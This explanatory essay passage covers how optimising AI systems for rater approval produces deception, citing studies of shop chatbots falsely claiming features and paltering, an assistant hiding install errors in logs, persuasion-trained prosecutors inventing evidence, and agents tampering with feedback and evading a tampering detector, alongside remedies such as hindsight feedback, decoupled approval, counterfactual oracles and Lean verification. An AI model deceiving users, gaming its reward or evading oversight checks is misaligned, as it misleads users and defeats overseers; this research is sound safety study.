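*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what such ratings reward. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. In a simulated shop, a chatbot had a table of product features that customers could not see. A language model played the customers, and its immediate satisfaction judgments were used to train the chatbot. The researchers then tested the chatbot on 3,600 scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it.

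| Status of the feature | Chatbot says it is present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of the trained chatbot's responses received the top rating. But its claims became much less useful. For a product equally likely to have or lack the feature, a yes from the original chatbot would be right 88% of the time, and a yes from the trained one only 59%.

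The trained chatbot also paltered more often, by 57.8 percentage points. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch it. On a scale from −1 to 1, a response with paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's outcome before training and 0.89 after.

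An AI judge classified the responses, but paltering is hard to classify. People who labeled such language agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, though the AI judge matched their majority view 70–90% of the time. The figures for product features are more reliable because the table records what was true.

### Ratings given after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same shop, moved the rating to after the purchase, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A customer talks to the chatbot and then buys a product or leaves. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K resolution, and the customer is told the outcome before giving feedback. Simulation avoids the expense of waiting for real outcomes and the harm of exposing people to bad ones.

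The researchers scored each outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on 10,000 simulated comparisons per task.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Customer's actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
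| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

They also tested two versions of a newer model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and could question the chatbot. Immediate ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once participants learned whether the product met their requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The immediate-feedback version also had a worse average outcome (−0.16 against 0.43) and a higher regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product (64% against 23%). Ratings from the end of the chat would have given a developer no reason to choose the better version. The study used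 only ten scenarios, so it is weaker evidence about other purchases than 200 participants might suggest.

Hindsight removes the benefit of making promises the customer will soon find to be false, but it doesn't expose false statements about options she never tries. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, which met her requirement, so the feedback would have been good. Customers who bought nothing also didn't learn anything new, so a chatbot could talk people out of good purchases without a penalty.

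Slow consequences are another gap. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, and D is the largest possible difference in reward at any step. If the rater sees only N steps ahead, the comparison between two outputs can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, two outputs can differ in total value by at most 10. Looking 10 steps ahead leaves a possible error of 3.1, and looking 40 steps ahead reduces it to 0.13. Scoring advice whose harm appears after years requires a long simulation, and predictions get less reliable the further ahead they go.

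### If the trained model predicts its own outcomes

Liang and colleagues argue that letting a chatbot's own model predict the consequences of its advice doesn't encourage the chatbot to manipulate the score, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation. An enthusiastic description then can't change the predicted outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The results in the table support this, since using the chatbot's own model lowered the customer's outcome only from 0.18 to 0.12.

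Independent predictions can still be wrong. If the simulator wrongly expects courts always to side with tenants, a chatbot can raise its score by advising every tenant to sue. The advice doesn't change the prediction, but it steers tenants towards the choice that the simulator overrates. Independence would fail if training updated the simulator along with the chatbot, because optimistic predictions would then earn higher ratings. Freezing a copy of the model before training prevents this but doesn't correct the simulator's existing errors. The shop is an easy test of both problems because predicting whether a television has a listed feature is much easier than predicting whether a landlord will return a deposit.

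### When hiding an error beats fixing it

Later feedback doesn't help if the reader never sees the consequence, such as the failed bookings in the experiments with simulated users. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this situation with an assistant that installs software while the reader sees only a log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and tries to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a hidden failure loses the reader a further r points.

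If the log doesn't mention the second package, the reader believes with probability h that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. To her, the silent log is worth

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A reported failure scores −4, so hiding it scores better whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, reporting the failure scores better only if the reader is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

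The original example has no way to repair a failure, but it is easy to add one. Take r = 1 and a fairly trusting reader with h = 0.1, and suppose that a visible repair attempt works a quarter of the time:

| Response to the failure | True value | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | −4 | −4 |
| Hide it | −5 | 0.4 |
| Attempt a repair | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Attempting the repair is the best choice and hiding the failure is the worst, but training on the reader's scores favors hiding.

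Lang and colleagues study cases where each situation always produces the same observation. The reader's average error then equals her average overestimate minus her average underestimate. If training produces behavior that she scores higher than the best behavior, although it is worse, that behavior must increase her overestimates or reduce her underestimates in a way that makes the behavior worse. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In their example of overjustification, a reader doubts that a silent log means success, so the assistant learns to print long logs that she doesn't want. Making readers more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

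### Showing the reader more

The direct remedy is to show the reader what she is scoring, as the white lines did for people judging the simulated robot's grasp. For cases where full access is expensive, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgments based on complete information with many cheaper ones.

More information helps only if the reader uses it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. The information also needs to come from a source that isn't arguing for the output. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares aids for people judging whether AI output is true, notes that asking a model to argue both for and against a claim may reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. A link to the relevant contract clause will probably help the tenant's raters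 more than another page of reasoning from the chatbot.

### Allowing for what the reader believed

If the reader can't see everything, the developer can try to interpret her score in light of what she thought had happened. In the installation example, she gives the silent log 0.4. Ordinary RLHF takes this as the value of a hidden failure. A learner that knows h = 0.1, and that stopping after the driver is worth 1, can instead solve

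0.4 = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · v

This gives v = −5, the true value of a hidden failure, and the incentive to hide it disappears.

The calculation is sensitive to the assumed belief. Suppose the reader's suspicion is actually 0.05. She gives the silent log 0.7, and a learner still using 0.1 infers v = −2. A hidden failure then scores higher than a reported one at −4, so training rewards hiding again. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback determines the values, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the error can grow considerably when the reader rarely suspects the problem, because the learner divides by that small probability.

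Sometimes even perfect knowledge of the reader's beliefs isn't enough to identify the reader's values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the reader considers both equally likely, valuing each at 11 leads to the same feedback as valuing suppression at 21 and no suppression at 1, since both pairs average 11. The learner might pick the second pair and reward suppression. In four simulated test cases, learning with the correct belief model found the best behavior three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback there left the values ambiguous.

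Real readers don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler description in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct or polite. Each feature has a value to the reader, and her score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. Suppose correctness is worth 3 points and politeness 1. A polite wrong answer that she is 90% sure is correct gets 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7. Once the learner has worked out the two values, it can apply them to the features the answer actually has and give it 1 point for its politeness.

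The basic version assumes that the developer knows which features matter to the reader, what she believes after each observation, and how strongly each feature is actually present. It also assumes that her feedback reflects her values and beliefs, and that her beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If she believes that every polite answer she sees is correct and every rude one is incorrect, the developer can't tell from her scores how much she values each quality.

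Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a reader this precisely. They show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the reader's features and beliefs allow, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under that model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but present no experiments. For the tenant's question, the developer would still need a reliable way to tell whether the answer is correct, which is what the rater's score was supposed to provide.

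## Limiting how far the score can steer the model

Even with better information, readers will accept some wrong answers, and nobody can describe readers' beliefs well enough to correct for every mistake. A developer can instead limit how much these errors affect the model, most simply by selecting less strongly for high scores.

### Weaker selection

In best-of-n selection, the developer sets the strength directly by choosing n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the selected answers diverge from the original model's by a KL divergence of at most

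ln n − (n − 1)/n

This formula can be far too high for a model with few possible outputs, though earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model can only output yes or no, with equal probability, selection can't move it by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. For long answers, where any exact wording is very unlikely, the formula is nearly exact at moderate n.

Beirami and colleagues also show that a selected answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh answer is one more draw and each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest.

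| n | Divergence, at most | Win rate over the original model, at most | Final share of a trick that starts at 1% and always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 14.9% |

The last column assumes that 1% of the tenant chatbot's answers contain an invented quotation from the contract, and that readers always give such an answer the top score. Selection picks one of these answers whenever the n answers include at least one, so their share becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Selection can never make an answer more than n times as likely as before. Under the exponential formula for RLHF given earlier, a large enough β could raise the share of answers with invented quotations from 1% to nearly 100%.

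Weak selection slows the spread of good behavior just as much as bad. If 1% of answers check the notice period first and readers always prefer those, best-of-4 selection raises their share to the same 3.9%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that limiting divergence also limits improvement. For example, if true quality is normally distributed among the original model's answers with standard deviation σ, selection with divergence KL can't raise or lower the average by more than σ · √(2 · KL), which is 1.13σ for n = 4 and 1.92σ for n = 16. Weak selection therefore makes most sense when the developer has little idea how often the readers are wrong. With gold labels for a sample of questions, the developer can measure true quality at several values of n and stop increasing n once it levels off.

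*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softer version of best-of-n selection, which picks one of the n answers at random but favors those with higher scores. When the reward model is so flawed that selecting strongly for high scores makes the answers worse, the softer version does better than ordinary best-of-n under some conditions.

These limits apply to a single round of selection. If the developer trains the model to reproduce the selected answers and then selects again, the gains compound. Four rounds of best-of-4 would raise the share of answers with invented quotations from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92%. A developer who selects repeatedly needs fresh evidence between rounds, from people or tests that did not supply the score.

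Meta combined weak selection with such checks when training its character chatbots. In Nie and colleagues' pipeline, a model writes several answers to a user's message, and the best one becomes a training example if its score passes a threshold. The predictors of thumbs-up clicks and continued chatting are used only to help rank these answers. According to the researchers, this keeps the rate at which the reward model scores the new version above the old one below 70%. After the twelfth version failed, they adopted a stricter general rule of keeping that rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Choosing the better of two answers would already give 67%, so the rule allows each new version to change only slightly.

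The next three versions followed the stricter rule, and engagement rose again. In the best of them, the share of users who engaged rose by 8.8%. But the evidence for the threshold is one clear failure and a few successes, and Nie and colleagues did not compare capped and uncapped training directly. The results suggest that a cap protects engagement from the reward model's mistakes. Because engagement is itself a user reaction, however, they can't show that a cap protects users from answers that are engaging and wrong.

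Before training the reward model, Meta also filters out pairs of answers that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model is less likely to learn these features as signs of quality.

### Penalties for forbidden tactics

A developer can also keep the reader's score but subtract points for known tricks, as the proposed correction for sycophancy does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested such penalties on models trained purely to persuade. The experiments used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor. A larger one played a juror, who could not see the list and reported a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward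 was the rise in that probability, whether or not its argument was true.

Against a skeptical juror who started at a 10% belief in guilt, 100 training steps increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag, for example, the prosecutor invented surveillance video from a pub. The trained models also distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe, for instance by saying that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. They fabricated more in two tasks they weren't trained on, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition.

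Legitimate tactics such as logical argument also correlated with larger rises in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. The setup made fabrication unusually effective, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A reader who could look up the evidence might have rejected much of what was fabricated.

Wei and colleagues then had an AI judge check each trial for 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. After 200 steps, the average number of forbidden tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The models also became less persuasive than in the original runs, with the rise in the juror's belief growing by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 75% and 130%. Results improved when the models first trained on 614 honest arguments written by a stronger model. The larger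 prosecutor then used 61% fewer forbidden tactics, and the rise in belief grew by 49%.

Measures that did not change the reward either wore off or failed. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use at first, but training for persuasion soon brought them back, even when the model's written reasoning mentioned the prohibition. Extra training in recognizing fabricated claims made the models almost perfect at recognizing them, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

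The penalty is 0.3 points per tactic, so a tactic still increases the model's score if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty also counts each tactic only once per trial, so after the first invented fact, the model can invent more without further penalty. This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted claims.

The audit also had a weakness, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the remaining tactics. If it overlooked some form of fabrication, that form would be rewarded and also be missing from the results. Doctoral students reviewed Qwen's verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). But the students could see the verdicts they were checking. The trials also came from untrained models and from models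 halfway through penalty training, so the check does not cover any tactics the final models had learned that Qwen would miss.

An earlier experiment shows that a penalty can fail to prevent tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained programs to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored each program's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so a program could raise its score by moving the blocks. An ordinary program tampered in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples. The researchers then trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by a separate test program, and they penalized whatever it flagged. A program trained with this penalty learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

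### Asking about an action the model did not take

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, which does not need to detect tampering. The model draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the tenant's chatbot can either look up the deposit rules, which the tenant values at 2 points, or send her a gift card, which she values at 1. After receiving a gift card, she is in such a good mood that she rates everything 3 points higher.

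| Action carried out | Her rating if asked about the lookup | Her rating if asked about the gift card |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the rules | 2 | 1 |
| Send a gift card | 5 | 4 |

In ordinary training, she rates the action she has just experienced. She gives the lookup 2 and the gift card 4, so the chatbot learns to send gift cards. With decoupled approval, all four combinations of experienced and rated action occur. If the two actions are equally likely, the lookup averages 3.5 and the gift card 2.5. Her good mood raises both averages by 1.5, so the difference is unchanged.

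The general proof works the same way. Let d be the supervisor's honest opinion of the action k that she is asked about, and let c be the distortion caused by the action carried out. The training step is proportional to

(d + c) · ∇ log π(k)

where π(k) is the model's probability of choosing k, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which its parameters must move to make k more likely. Because the model draws the two actions independently, the average contribution of c is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The second average is always zero, since the probabilities add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The distortion therefore adds noise to training but does not push it in any direction.

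In the apple world, decoupling reduced tampering to 6% of episodes, from 18% for an otherwise identical program that asked about its own actions. A program with secure feedback also moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. Most of the drop from the original 78% came from training both programs on approval of each action instead of a total of later rewards, which removed the incentive to create opportunities for tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test human supervisors.

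The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the supervisor considers. That assumption fails when the text under review is persuasive. The tenant doesn't receive a gift card by reading a proposal to send one, but she is exposed to an answer's confident tone and invented quotations as soon as she reads it. If a wrong answer is worth 1 point and its tone adds 3 to its own rating, it will be rated above a careful answer worth 2, even with decoupling. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that these actions break the guarantee. They suspect that training might still go well if the model rarely chooses them, but leave this to future work.

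Decoupling could still help with influence that builds up during a conversation, such as early flattery that makes a user more generous with later ratings. But the supervisor has to judge messages the model never sends. These have no real outcomes to observe, so the delayed ratings described earlier would work only with simulated outcomes.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Another way to remove the incentive is to reward the model only when its answer can't influence anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design like this, called a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, called erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the reward is zero.

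Suppose the tenant asks how much of her $1,200 deposit she will recover. If she gets no answer or reads "$1,000", she will dispute the landlord's deductions and is equally likely to recover $1,200 or $800. If she reads "$800", she will accept $800 without a dispute. The score is −(F − o)², where F is the amount she recovers and o is the prediction, both in hundreds of dollars. Erasures occur 1% of the time.

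| Prediction | Average score if she reads it | Average score if nobody reads it | Expected reward of a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −4 | −4 | 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04 |
| $800 | 0 | −8 | 0.01 × (−8) = −0.08 |

An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after she reads its answer, does best by predicting $800. Reading that prediction lowers her average recovery by $200, which makes the prediction accurate. The counterfactual oracle does best by predicting $1,000, the average she would recover without its help. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the prediction equals the true average. In the causal diagrams of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the incentive to influence the outcome disappears because nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer can affect the reward.

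The design works only for questions that an automatic system can settle later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the system receives the result. The people asking must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could then base its prediction on how they will react to the second's answer. Finally, the automatic system must be secure against manipulation.

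Even an accurate answer predicts only what would happen if nobody read it. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without publicity therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network became accurate for erased predictions, but when predictions were published, actual profits were 30% higher than predicted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want answers that ignore their own effects when they ask about risks, since a good warning should lead them to prevent what it predicts. It also proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so people always get an answer. That version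 presumably depends on how well the model predicts what would happen.

Learning is slow because only erased answers provide feedback. If 1% of answers are erased, 10,000 questions yield about 100 training examples. The method also cannot reward a good explanation, because an explanation that nobody reads has no effect to measure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, instead limits which answers the oracle can give. People read every answer, but the oracle has to choose from a short list that they consider safe. For the tenant, the list might be "yes", "no" and "it depends on the notice period". This prevents flattery and invented quotations, but it also prevents the oracle from explaining its answer. Giving an answer can still cause it to come true, so the design suits questions whose outcome does not depend on what people are told.

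### Taking correctness away from the reader

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes judge correctness without any reader, as it did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mentioned earlier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published only the Lean code. Lean's kernel is a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules, so f in the approval identity is zero, and an elegant or confident style could not have helped a wrong proof.

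*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory.

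The first check still depends on human judgment, because people have to agree that a short piece of code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it could earn approval by proving something easier that looks similar. Here the statement existed before the proof, so the model could not change it.

A mathematical paper written for people has no such protection. On the same day, according to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

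Few questions that people ask chatbots can be stated formally. In the tenant's case, a program could check the arithmetic in the landlord's deductions and whether a quoted clause appears in the contract. It could not determine whether the clause applies to her, so that part of the score would still depend on someone's judgment.

A perfect check of correctness also doesn't make a proof readable, as the unintelligible solutions in the work on prover-verifier games showed. But it lets people improve readability without risking correctness. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used a computer to confirm that it proves the same theorems. A developer could do the same in training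 by letting readers' ratings decide between versions of a proof only after a checker has accepted each one.

This protection ends when someone translates the code into ordinary language. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers. The November 22 draft relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove, although the Lean proof has no such gaps. Translating a written argument into Lean can also fail. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. A mathematician who finds a written explanation convincing is judging the text, not the checked proof. Only a comprehension check, such as a transfer task, could show whether she has understood the proof.
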